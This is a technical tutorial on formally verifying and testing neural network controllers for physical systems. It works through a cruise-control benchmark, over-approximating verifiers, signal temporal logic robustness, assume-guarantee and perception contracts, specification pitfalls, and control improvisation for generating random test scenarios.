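# Formal verification and randomised methods for training and certifying neural network controllers

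## What a safety proof for a neural network controller consists of

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that sets the inputs of a physical system, such as the throttle and brakes of a car or the flow rate of a drug pump. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. A safety proof is a mathematical argument that the controller and plant together never break a stated requirement, for any starting state within a stated range and any disturbance within stated limits. Software carries out most of the search for such a proof.

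Testing alone cannot show that a neural network controller is safe, because any finite set of test runs leaves almost all inputs untried. Networks can react wrongly to very slight changes in their inputs (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*), so an untried input may fail even if a similar one passed. Chip designers also cannot test every input, and they routinely use formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with stating requirements mathematically and proving that a system meets them. These methods are harder to apply to a trained network controlling a moving machine, because both the network and the machine add difficulties.

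### The controller, the plant and the loop

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the products, adds a constant $\theta$ called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function $f$:

$$y = f\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + \theta\Big)$$

A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Training sets the weights and biases. If training stops, the network is a fixed function from measurements to commands, and we can prove properties of it as we would for any other function.

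The difficulty is the number of cases. Once we know which ReLU neurons are on (positive sum) and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula. But a network with 100 such neurons has up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns, about $10^{30}$. Although far fewer occur over a small range of inputs, checking them one by one still soon becomes impractical.

The plant obeys equations of motion, $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$, where $x$ is the state (positions, speeds and so on), $u$ is the control input and $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state changes. The plant moves continuously, but the controller runs in discrete ticks. At each tick the network receives the current state and computes $u$. The actuators then hold $u$ constant until the next tick, an arrangement called sample-and-hold. Many analyses also divide the plant's motion into time steps and write $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$, where $\pi$ is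 the network and $f$ now gives the next state. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this form.

Such details can change whether a controller meets its requirement. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among tools that verify loops of this kind. Three tools proved that a controller for a single pendulum meets its requirement under sample-and-hold. A fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, where the network's output changes at every instant, and the same controller fails the requirement under that assumption.

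The plant and controller together form the closed loop. An open-loop property concerns only the network, for example that its output stays below a given value for a given set of inputs. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, points out that open-loop tools cannot establish that a control system stays safe over time. Each command changes the plant's state, which becomes the network's next input, so a long run of commands that each look reasonable can still end in a collision.

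### A cruise controller as the example

A standard small example is the adaptive cruise controller among the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. Two cars drive in line. The rear one, the ego car, carries the controller, which should hold a set speed of 30 m/s and keep a safe distance from the lead car. Each car has a position $x$, a speed $v$ and an acceleration $a$, so the plant's state has six numbers. Both cars obey the same equations:

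$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{a} = -2a + 2a_c - \mu v^2$$

Here $a_c$ is the commanded acceleration and $\mu = 0.0001$ is the air drag coefficient. The last equation makes the real acceleration lag behind the command by roughly half a second.

The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap of 1.4 s, the ego car's speed, the distance $D_{rel} = x_{lead} - x_{ego}$ and the relative speed. Its output is the ego car's $a_c$, which it renews every 0.1 s. At time zero the lead car brakes, with $a_c = -2$. The requirement is that for the next 5 s, which is 50 control periods,

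$$D_{rel} \ge D_{safe} = 10 + 1.4\, v_{ego}.$$

The cars may start anywhere in these intervals:

| | Lead car | Ego car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

At the start the cars are between 79 and 100 m apart and the required distance is at most 52.28 m, so even the tightest start leaves 26.72 m to spare. Neglecting drag, the lead car slows to about 23 m/s in five seconds. If the ego car held its speed, the gap would shrink from the tightest start to 67.5 m, which is still safe, and the requirement would break only after about 6.7 s. A controller that ignored the braking would therefore pass, so a proof mainly has to rule out that the network speeds the car up from any of the infinitely many starts in the table. Because the requirement can break soon after five seconds, a five-second proof is also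 weak evidence that the car would be safe at ten seconds.

### What a verifier takes in and gives back

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system $S$, a model of the environment $E$, and a property $\Phi$ that $S$ should satisfy in $E$. For the cruise controller, $S$ is the network and the ego car's equations. $E$ is the lead car, its braking command and the table of starting intervals. $\Phi$ is the property that the inequality above holds at every instant of the five seconds. $E$ does not include a lead car that brakes at 6 m/s², so a proof does not cover that case.

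In this example, $\Phi$ is an avoid property because it forbids the loop from entering a set of unsafe states. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) pairs it with a reach property, which requires every run to enter a goal set within the time limit. The paper also models disturbances explicitly. Each step adds an unknown $\epsilon$ from a set of admissible perturbations, so a single starting state leads to a set of next states, and the proof must cover all of them.

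In the classical scheme the answer is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run that violates $\Phi$. Tools for neural networks need a third answer, so the verifier α,β-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

The scoring rules of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for open-loop tools, suggest how the field weighs these answers. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150, as many as fifteen correct ones earn. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, add that the organisers generally do not know the true answer beforehand. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce an input that anyone can run through the network.

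### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes a property. Most practical tools achieve soundness through over-approximation. They compute a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones, and check the property on that set.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. It extends a toy function from the tutorial by Li and colleagues. The input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

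$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 3.$$

The true output ranges from 2.5, at $x = 0.5$, to 3, at both ends. A simple verifier bounds each neuron separately. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, the sum lies between −1 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. The output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ also lies between 0 and 1. The verifier therefore bounds $y$ between $0 - 1 + 3 = 2$ and $1 - 0 + 3 = 4$. The value 4 is impossible because it would need $x = 1$ in the first neuron and $x = 0$ in the second, but both neurons receive the same $x$, which the separate bounds don't take into account.

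Now consider some properties:

- $y \le 4.5$. The upper bound of 4 settles it: proved.
- $y \le 2.9$. The bound does not help, but trying $x = 0$ gives $y = 3$, a counterexample.
- $y \le 3.5$. This is true, so nobody will ever find a counterexample, but the bound of 4 is too loose to prove it. The honest answer is "unknown".

*FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations for network outputs, calls this last outcome a "don't know" state. Splitting the input range can resolve it. For $x$ between 0 and 0.5, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is always zero, so $y \le 3$. For $x$ between 0.5 and 1, the bound becomes $1 - 0.5 + 3 = 3.5$. Both halves satisfy $y \le 3.5$, which proves the property. Repeated splitting, on input ranges or on whether a neuron is on or off, is called branch and bound. Current open-loop verifiers use it to recover completeness.

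Completeness has limits, though. Checking even simple properties of a network in isolation is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case. The latest revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* points out that verifying closed loops is harder still. It is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, however long it runs. This is true even of deciding whether a linear hybrid system, which mixes simple continuous motion with discrete switches, can reach a given state.

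An "unknown" result often has more to do with the tool and its settings than with the controller. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP results, the tool CORA returned "unknown" for one of the double-pendulum controllers after 5.6 s. CROWN-Reach, which split the starting set into 225 boxes, proved the same property in 67 s.

Engineers also over-approximate environments. If they don't know how the lead driver brakes, they can let the braking command take any value in a range, and the proof then covers every driver who stays within that range. Seshia and colleagues think that in rush-hour traffic, a model this loose is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

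### Proof, probability and testing

A proof covers every case in the model. For the cruise controller, that means every starting condition in the table and every instant of the five seconds, with no probabilities involved. The proof depends on the model, so if the real car's brakes lag by a full second, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer applies to the car.

A probabilistic guarantee is weaker but usually takes less computation. An engineer draws starting states at random from some distribution, using a sampling bound to decide how many, and simulates each one. The engineer then concludes that the probability of failure is at most ε, using a procedure that gives a wrong conclusion with probability at most β. A small set of starting states may still lead to failure. The guarantee also holds only for the sampled distribution, and real traffic may follow a different one. Kaulen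 and colleagues report that NNV, a VNN-COMP entrant, offers a statistical method called conformal prediction alongside its exact analysis. Conformal prediction gives only probabilistic guarantees, but it copes better with large networks and inputs.

Testing, including falsification (a guided search for a counterexample), covers only the runs performed. It can show that a controller is unsafe but not that it is safe. Because testers can treat the whole system as a black box, they can handle networks far too large for proof. A Stanford AI Lab article on black-box safety validation describes this as trading formal guarantees for scalability.

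A simulator integrates the equations of motion only approximately, so even a simulated failure should be checked. When CORA finds a violating run, it recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds before reporting it, because simulations "are not sound", as Sasaki and colleagues write.

An engineer may learn less about how a car behaves on the road from a proof about a crude model than from many well-chosen tests on the real car. The evidence is strongest when a proof covers the model and tests check how closely the model matches the car.

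### Five obstacles to verified AI

When Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote their paper in 2016, they were asking why the scheme of $S$, $E$ and $\Phi$ does not simply carry over to systems that learn. They revised the text more than once, and Communications of the ACM published an article version in July 2022. The latest revision names five challenges:

1. Environment modelling: a car in traffic meets unknown variables and unpredictable people, so nobody can write down $E$ with confidence.
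2. Formal specification: some tasks resist definition (what, mathematically, is a pedestrian?), and so $\Phi$ may be impossible to state for a perception component.
3. Modelling learning systems: networks can have millions of parameters and very large inputs, and some keep changing in use, which makes $S$ itself hard to model.
4. Scalable design and verification of models and data: the engines that prove properties and generate test data need several advances before they can handle systems of this size.
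5. Correct-by-construction design: engineers lack a design process that builds verification in, so that the finished system meets $\Phi$ from the outset.

To address the problem of scale, they propose a new class of "compositional, randomized, and quantitative formal methods". Compositional methods verify parts separately and combine the results. Randomised methods generate random test inputs that obey formal constraints and follow a required distribution. Quantitative methods return a number instead of the yes or no that older tools give. In the October 2017 version, they called only for randomised and quantitative methods.

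These obstacles are in some respects less serious for controllers than for perception. The cruise network takes five inputs rather than a camera image, and its requirement can be written in one line. Environment modelling and scale remain serious obstacles. The ARCH-COMP networks of 2026 have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle to verifying nonlinear closed loops.

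### The order of work

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), divides the field into learning a controller and verifying it, though in practice the two alternate.

An engineer first writes down $\Phi$ and $E$ precisely enough for a computer, ideally with a robustness value that measures by how much a run meets the requirement. The engineer then tests the controller on random scenarios that obey $E$, and after that runs a guided search for failures. Its results help to choose between designs and to retrain them. Testing comes before any proof because trying to prove a false property wastes effort. On most benchmarks, CORA also simulates random runs first and attempts a proof only if none of them fails.

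The proofs build on one another. The first bounds the network's output, the next establishes that the closed loop is safe over a fixed time, and the last establishes safety and stability without a time limit. If a proof fails although the controller seems safe, the engineer can retrain or repair the network to make it easier to verify, or settle for a probabilistic guarantee from samples. The engineer then checks where the deployed system differs from the model and assembles the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. The engineer also adds run-time protection for situations the evidence does not cover.

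## Writing the safety requirement and describing the environment

An engineer who wants a computer to check an instruction such as "do not collide" has to choose which quantities to measure, what limits to set on them and when those limits apply. The engineer also has to state what behaviour of the surroundings the controller must cope with. A verifier cannot check whether these choices were sensible, so every later proof can succeed without revealing a mistake in them.

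### From "do not collide" to a formula

Sasaki and colleagues ask whether the cars collide within 5 s under the cruise controller, but they formalise the requirement as the safe-distance rule, which is much stricter. An ego car that holds its speed from the tightest starting conditions breaks the rule after about 6.7 s but reaches the lead car's position only after about 10.4 s. The stricter rule is sensible because it leaves room to react, but a counterexample to it is not necessarily a crash.

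The rule's inequality still lacks a time. Engineers usually add one with signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced. An STL formula starts from inequalities of the form $f(x) \ge 0$ and combines them with "not", "and", "or" and three temporal operators. Each operator carries a time interval $[a,b]$, counted from the current moment:

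- Always, $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at every moment in the interval.
- Eventually, $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at one or more moments in the interval.
- Until, $\varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$: $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment in the interval, and $\varphi_1$ holds from now up to that moment.

For the cruise controller, the margin is $m = D_{rel} - 10 - 1.4\,v_{ego}$ and the requirement is $G_{[0,5]}(m \ge 0)$. *OVERT* (2021), a paper on verifying controllers in discrete time, uses the same inequality under $G_{1:55}$, where the numbers count steps of 0.1 s. That version covers half a second more but does not constrain the margin between steps.

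### The robustness value

A yes-or-no verdict treats a gap that is one centimetre too short in the same way as a crash. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed a number instead, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, compute this robustness value $\rho$ recursively, from the inequalities upwards:

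$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(f \ge 0,\ t) &= f(x(t))\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\ t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\ \rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
\rho(\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]} \varphi_2,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t')} \rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big)
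\end{aligned}$$

The value of "or" is the maximum of the values of its two parts. For "until", we compute the smaller of $\varphi_2$'s value at $t'$ and $\varphi_1$'s lowest value before $t'$, for each moment $t'$ at which $\varphi_2$ might come true. The value of "until" is the largest of these results.

At the tightest start of the cruise benchmark the margin is 26.72 m. Suppose again that the ego car holds its speed while the lead car brakes. Ignoring drag, the run looks like this:

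| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 79.0 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 73.7 | 67.5 |
| Margin (m) | 26.7 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 25.6 | 21.4 | 15.2 |

The gap grows at first because the lead car starts out faster. The "always" operator takes the minimum over time, so the run's robustness value is 15.2 m, the margin at the last instant. Donzé and Maler also state that any other run whose margin differs from this one by less than 15.2 m at every instant also satisfies the requirement. A value of exactly zero doesn't show whether a run satisfies the formula, because the formula and its negation both score zero.

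The value is insensitive to timing. Donzé and Maler point out that if a signal is required to become positive between two given times, a signal that is positive for most of that period scores the same as one that turns positive just before the deadline, provided their peaks are equal. They define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

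### Safety, reach and reach-avoid requirements

Engineers also call an avoid property, such as the cruise requirement, a safety requirement, and write it as an "always" formula. Another safety requirement from the ARCH-COMP set is that all four state variables of a cart on a spring must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 s. A controller can often satisfy such a formula by doing very little. For example, an ego car can keep its distance by braking to a standstill.

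A reach requirement rules this out with an "eventually" formula. In the unicycle benchmark, a simple car model must enter a small goal set around the origin within 10 s. The navigation benchmark has a reach-avoid requirement. A robot must keep out of a square obstacle for 6 s and be inside a goal region at the end. The formula "no obstacle until goal" is weaker, because it lets the robot hit the obstacle after it has touched the goal. Its value is still easy to interpret, since a robot that passes the obstacle with 0.3 m to spare and later gets 0.2 m inside the goal scores at least 0.2.

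When disturbances affect the system, "reaching the goal" can have more than one meaning. Akinwande and colleagues require, for each starting state, a single time step at which every state the disturbances could produce lies in the goal. Applying an "eventually" formula to each run separately is a weaker requirement, because it allows two runs from the same starting state to enter the goal at different steps.

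### A contract for the network

All these requirements concern the closed loop, but the network only sets $a_c$. An assume-guarantee contract $(A, G)$ links the two, where $A$ contains the inputs the component is assumed to receive and $G$ the behaviour it must then produce. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) writes this for a control component with external input $w$ and state $x$ as the requirement that $(w,x) \in G$ whenever $w \in A$.

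A contract for the cruise network follows from the table above. Suppose the network never commands more than some constant acceleration $c$. Compared with holding its speed, the ego car then gains at most $4.5c$ m/s and $10.25c$ m in five seconds. The margin at 5 s is at least

$$15.22 - 10.25c - 1.4 \times 4.5c = 15.22 - 16.55c,$$

which stays positive up to $c = 0.92$. This gives a contract:

- Assume that the cars start within the benchmark's intervals, that the lead car's command never falls below −2 m/s², and that the measurements are exact.
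- Guarantee $a_c \le 0.9$ m/s² throughout the five seconds.

As long as the network has kept to the limit so far, the ego car's speed cannot exceed about 34.3 m/s and the gap cannot fall below about 58.3 m. An open-loop verifier therefore only has to check the guarantee for inputs within such bounds, and the closed-loop requirement follows. But the contract is sufficient for safety, not necessary. A network that commands 1.5 m/s² for half a second from a gap of 100 m breaks the contract but may still be safe. If the check fails, the engineer can try a limit that depends on the gap before concluding that the network is at fault.

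Contracts also save work when a component changes. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) notes that every component that meets the refining contract also meets the original. A retrained network that never commands more than 0.5 m/s² could replace the old one without a new argument about the cars.

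In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) give each component of an emergency-braking system its own requirement. The perception system must estimate the distance to within a set error. The controller must brake fully if the estimate is below a danger threshold that depends on speed, and the actuator must then slow the car by a given amount. A machine-checkable proof can show that these requirements together imply the requirement on the whole car.

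Contracts are hard to write by hand when components influence each other. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, treat the influence of neighbouring subsystems as a disturbance and compute the largest one under which each local requirement still holds. They then adjust the assumptions and guarantees until they are compatible. Engineers can also derive a controller's limits from a proof about the combined continuous and discrete system, as *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does for cruise control.

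### Two ways to describe the environment

The assumption that the lead car's command never falls below −2 describes the environment as a set, without specifying which braking patterns are likely. Here, guaranteeing safety for the whole set is no harder than guaranteeing it for constant braking at the limit, because that is the worst case.

Wider sets lead to false alarms. To cover emergency stops, an engineer might let the command fall to −8 m/s². Under the benchmark's equations, a lead car that brakes this hard stops after about 4.5 s and then drives backwards, because the equations allow negative speeds. A counterexample that depends on the lead car reversing is a false alarm, and the engineer has to recognise it and add the missing constraint.

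Other alarms involve behaviour that is possible but perhaps very rare. VerticalCAS, another ARCH-COMP benchmark, advises a pilot once a second how to avoid an approaching aircraft, and the pilot may often choose between three accelerations. Sasaki and colleagues report that, with the aircraft initially descending at 22.5 ft/s, CORA proved the system safe for a pilot who always takes the middle option but found a violation for one who always takes the option that brings the aircraft closer together. A set that contains all the options must include the second pilot, even if such a pilot is very unlikely.

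A probability distribution can weigh such cases. Vin and colleagues define theirs with a program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. The safety requirement then becomes probabilistic too. In their example, regulators require a given confidence that, in at least a given percentage of cases, the car never comes closer than a set distance.

The result then depends on an estimated distribution. Suppose 2 of 2,000 recorded braking episodes were harder than the controller can handle. The estimated rate is 0.1%, but if the true rate were 0.3%, a sample of this size would still contain two or fewer such episodes about 6% of the time. Seshia and colleagues therefore want the model to include uncertainty about the probabilities, for instance as ranges. They suggest using distributions where the data support them and sets elsewhere. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with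 Foundation Models* (2026) adds that an argument about the whole system that uses a probabilistic guarantee for one component must keep that guarantee's assumptions about the input distribution.

### The operating domain

The operating domain is the range of conditions under which the engineer claims the requirement holds, such as starting states, traffic, road, weather and light. The cruise benchmark's domain, for example, doesn't include a parked car ahead.

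The verification result can change with the domain. *NNV* (2020), which presents the verifier of that name, tests a cruise-control network with the same number of layers and neurons but lets the cars start as little as 59 m apart, only 6.3 m more than the safe-distance rule requires. With lead-car speeds of 29 to 30 m/s, the network is unsafe under the nonlinear plant model but safe under the simpler linear model used to train it.

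A domain can also show where proof is possible. In the emergency-braking example, the radar's maker guarantees its accuracy only if the car in front has a certain width, and the laser's maker only if the air is free of rain and snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, which is within a given error of the true distance whenever two of the readings are. Vin and colleagues therefore prove the perception contract for wide cars in clear air and use simulations for the remaining conditions. This gives a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system under all conditions with the same amount of computation.

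The car also has to detect when it has left the domain. Seshia and colleagues recommend assumptions that sensors can monitor while the system runs, but report extracting them automatically only in very simple cases. A cruise controller can measure the gap to the car ahead, but not how hard that car's driver will brake in the next second.

### Cameras and the missing specification

So far the network has received the distance as a number. If the distance comes from camera images instead, the engineer also needs a specification for the component that turns images into distances or detects people, and nobody knows how to write a complete one. A definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels would have to include somebody in a wheelchair or behind an umbrella and exclude a life-size figure on a poster. Engineers often use labelled images as the specification, but these define the correct output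 only for the images in the set.

Seshia and colleagues propose to specify the behaviour of the whole loop instead, for example that the car keeps a minimum distance from any object, and to derive the requirement on perception from that. *Safe AI* (2022) formalises this using $S$, the set of safe states, and $wp(S)$, the set of perception outputs for which the controller keeps the system in $S$. Perception is good enough if $perception(x) \in wp(S)$ for every $x \in S$. Suppose a cruise controller keeps the measured margin at 5 m or more. The true margin stays positive as long as the distance estimate is wrong by less than 5 m, and one can check this condition without defining what a car is.

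The derived condition is called a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a map $M$ from each state to a set of possible perception outputs, with two properties. $M$ must contain what the real component outputs, and the closed loop must remain safe whichever output in $M$ occurs. The engineer has to balance these properties. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) explains that an $M$ containing every conceivable output is useless for proving safety, while one that copies the network exactly is no easier to analyse than the network.

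The contract has to cover the states that the system reaches, but those states depend on perception, so the method can look circular. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which studies vision-based aircraft landing, argues that a very crude over-approximation of these states is enough to start with.

It is harder to show that the real component stays within $M$, because this is a claim about all images the camera could take anywhere in the operating domain, and no formula describes that set. Engineers mostly have to sample it, so this step of the argument is usually only probabilistic. Someone also still has to decide what the requirement means, such as whether a drifting plastic bag counts when the car must keep its distance from "any object". A retrained controller that tolerates only smaller errors than the old one needs a new perception contract.

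Other proposals replace this difficulty with a different one. *CAMUS* (2019) uses a simulator, where the position of every pedestrian in the scene is known, but the resulting specification covers only simulated images. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) trains a second network to recognise the input condition of interest, but that network can be wrong.

### Errors in specifications

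A formula can hold vacuously, because the condition that triggers its requirement never occurs. One example by Maler and Ničković requires that after a trigger rises, a signal must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. If the trigger never rises, every run satisfies this. Similarly, an engineer might require the cruise controller to brake hard whenever the gap falls below 40 m. In the run tabulated above, the gap never falls below 67.5 m, so the formula scores at least 27.5 whatever the network does, which looks like a comfortable margin. An engineer can detect this by replacing the required response with something impossible. If the formula still holds, the response was never tested. Contradictory assumptions about the environment are worse, because no behaviour satisfies them and every property becomes provable.

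Unit errors may be obvious or go unnoticed. If the ego car's speed enters the safe-distance rule in km/h, the required gap becomes 162 m and the requirement fails at once. If the gap enters in feet, the starting margin becomes 207, and runs that break the rule may pass. The ARCH-COMP report seems to contain a unit error. It lists VerticalCAS advisories to climb or descend at 1500 ft/s or more, which is faster than sound and presumably should be feet per minute. In the model, the pilot stops accelerating once the climb rate complies with the advisory, so an engineer who copied the unit literally would verify an aircraft that accelerates for the entire encounter.

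Mixed units also distort robustness values. If a formula combines the gap rule with a speed limit, the minimum compares metres with metres per second. A run with 15.2 m and 1.8 m/s to spare scores 1.8, which does not reflect the size of the gap margin. Dividing each margin by a typical size for that quantity makes them comparable, although choosing that size takes judgement.

A horizon that is too short misses failures that are already developing. The run with constant speed scores +15.2 m over 5 s but −15.4 m over 8 s. A margin that is still falling at the end of the horizon, as in the table, is a warning sign. However, a longer horizon needs a model that remains valid for that long. In the benchmark model, even with gentle braking at −2 m/s², the lead car stops after about 16.5 s and then begins to reverse.

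## Generating random scenarios that obey formal constraints

Once an engineer has written down the requirement and the environment, the first problem in testing is choosing the test cases. Drawing everything at random wastes most of the effort. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that if 12 cars take random positions and directions, the result is at best unrealistic, with cars facing sideways or backwards, and at worst impossible, with cars overlapping. Random driving commands have the same problem. Suppose the lead car either brakes or coasts in each of 60 time slots, and a rule forbids braking in two successive slots. Only about one random pattern in 284,000 obeys the rule.

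Hand-written test cases obey the rules but lack variety. Someone writing ten tests for the cruise controller will probably make the lead car brake early, late, gently and hard, but may not think of a driver who brakes, releases the pedal and brakes again.

### Control improvisation

Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, define a problem that combines validity with variety. It grew out of computer-generated jazz, where a melody has to fit the harmony, resemble a given tune and differ from one performance to the next. The task is to build a generator of random sequences that meets three conditions:

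- Hard constraint: every sequence satisfies it, with probability 1.
- Soft constraint: a sequence satisfies it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. (This ε has nothing to do with the failure probability in a sampled guarantee.)
- Randomness: no single sequence has a probability above a cap $\rho$. Optionally, every allowed sequence has at least a minimum probability $\lambda$.

For the cruise controller, a test might consist of six one-second slots, and in each the lead car's command is either −2 m/s² (brake, B) or 0 (coast, C). The hard constraint is that the car brakes in exactly three slots, which allows 20 patterns. The soft constraint is that the braking comes in two separate bursts, as in stop-and-go traffic. Of the 20 patterns, 12 satisfy the soft constraint, for example BBCBCC, while four have one burst and four have three bursts.

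The cap on each sequence's probability stops the generator from producing the same few sequences most of the time. Testers who want every allowed sequence to have a chance of appearing can set the floor $\lambda$ above zero. If either bound equals $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of allowed sequences, the distribution must be uniform.

### When a generator exists

Let $I$ be the set of allowed sequences and $A$ the set of those that also satisfy the soft constraint, here called preferred. Fremont, Donzé and colleagues (2014), in an earlier paper also called *Control Improvisation*, proved that without a floor ($\lambda = 0$) a generator exists exactly when

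$$|I| \ge \frac{1}{\rho} \quad\text{and}\quad |A| \ge \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\rho}.$$

Both conditions are necessary. The probabilities of the allowed sequences add up to 1 and none exceeds $\rho$, so there must be at least $1/\rho$ of them. The preferred sequences need a total probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, so there must be at least $(1-\varepsilon)/\rho$ of those.

The conditions are also sufficient. If $|A| \ge 1/\rho$, the generator can choose uniformly from $A$. Otherwise, it gives each preferred sequence the maximum probability $\rho$ and spreads the remainder, $1-\rho|A|$, evenly over the other allowed sequences. The remainder is at most $\varepsilon$ by the second condition, and the first condition gives $1-\rho|A| \le \rho(|I|-|A|)$, so none of the other sequences has probability above $\rho$.

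For the braking patterns with $\rho = 1/16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the conditions require at least 16 allowed patterns and at least $0.75 \times 16 = 12$ preferred ones. Both hold, since there are 20 allowed patterns, of which 12 are preferred. The generator can give each preferred pattern probability 1/16, for a total of 3/4, and each of the other eight probability 1/32. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the second condition would require at least 12.8 preferred patterns, so no generator exists. The engineer could then raise the cap to 1/15, which requires exactly 12 preferred patterns, or relax the soft constraint.

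A floor adds two conditions, $|I| \le 1/\lambda$ and $|I|-|A| \le \varepsilon/\lambda$. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the highest possible floor is 1/32. A floor does not guarantee that a pattern appears in a given batch. A pattern with probability 1/32 has a 4% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

### Building the generator from automata

The theorem requires only the sizes of two sets, but listing their members soon becomes impossible. Deterministic finite automata make the listing unnecessary. Such an automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. An automaton that checks for three braking slots only has to track how many it has read so far. One that checks for two bursts tracks the number of bursts and whether the previous slot was a braking slot.

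The construction has five steps:

1. Combine the two automata into one that runs both at once and accepts the preferred sequences. Build a second one that accepts the allowed sequences that are not preferred.
2. Work backwards from the last slot and count, for each state, how many ways of continuing lead to acceptance. The counts at the start give 12 and 8.
3. Check the feasibility conditions.
4. For each test, choose the preferred set with probability 3/4 and the other set with probability 1/4.
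5. Build the sequence symbol by symbol, choosing each symbol with a probability proportional to the number of ways to finish after it.

For example, step 5 can produce BBCBCC as follows. Of the 12 preferred patterns, 6 start with B, so the generator chooses B with probability 6/12. Three of these six continue with another B, and all three then have to coast. The last braking slot can be the fourth, fifth or sixth, so the generator picks the fourth with probability 1/3. The product is $\tfrac{6}{12}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6}\cdot 1\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{12}$. Multiplying this by the 3/4 from step 4 gives 1/16.

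The method discards no samples, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the automata and the length of the sequence. An automaton with three states is enough for the 60-slot rule on which plain random sampling fails.

*Algorithmic Improvisation* (Fremont, 2019) applies the method to patrol robots, whose routes should be hard to predict. In one demonstration, a drone has to visit five places, never the same one twice in a row, and recharge after at most three visits. The soft constraint is that 80% of the routes visit each place exactly once. No route has a probability above about 1/2000.

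These generators can choose a whole sequence before the run starts, which does not suit a lead driver who reacts to the car behind. For such cases, Fremont develops reactive control improvisation, which produces a strategy that satisfies all three conditions whatever the other side does.

### Constraints that make the problem hard

How hard it is to build a generator depends on the form in which the engineer writes the constraints. Fremont and colleagues prove the following:

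| Form of the constraints | Exact solution |
|---|---|
| Two deterministic automata | Polynomial time |
| A deterministic automaton and an unambiguous grammar | Polynomial time |
| A nondeterministic and a deterministic automaton | #P-hard |
| Two unambiguous grammars | #P-hard |
| Boolean formulas | #P-hard |
| Deterministic automata with several soft constraints | #P-hard |

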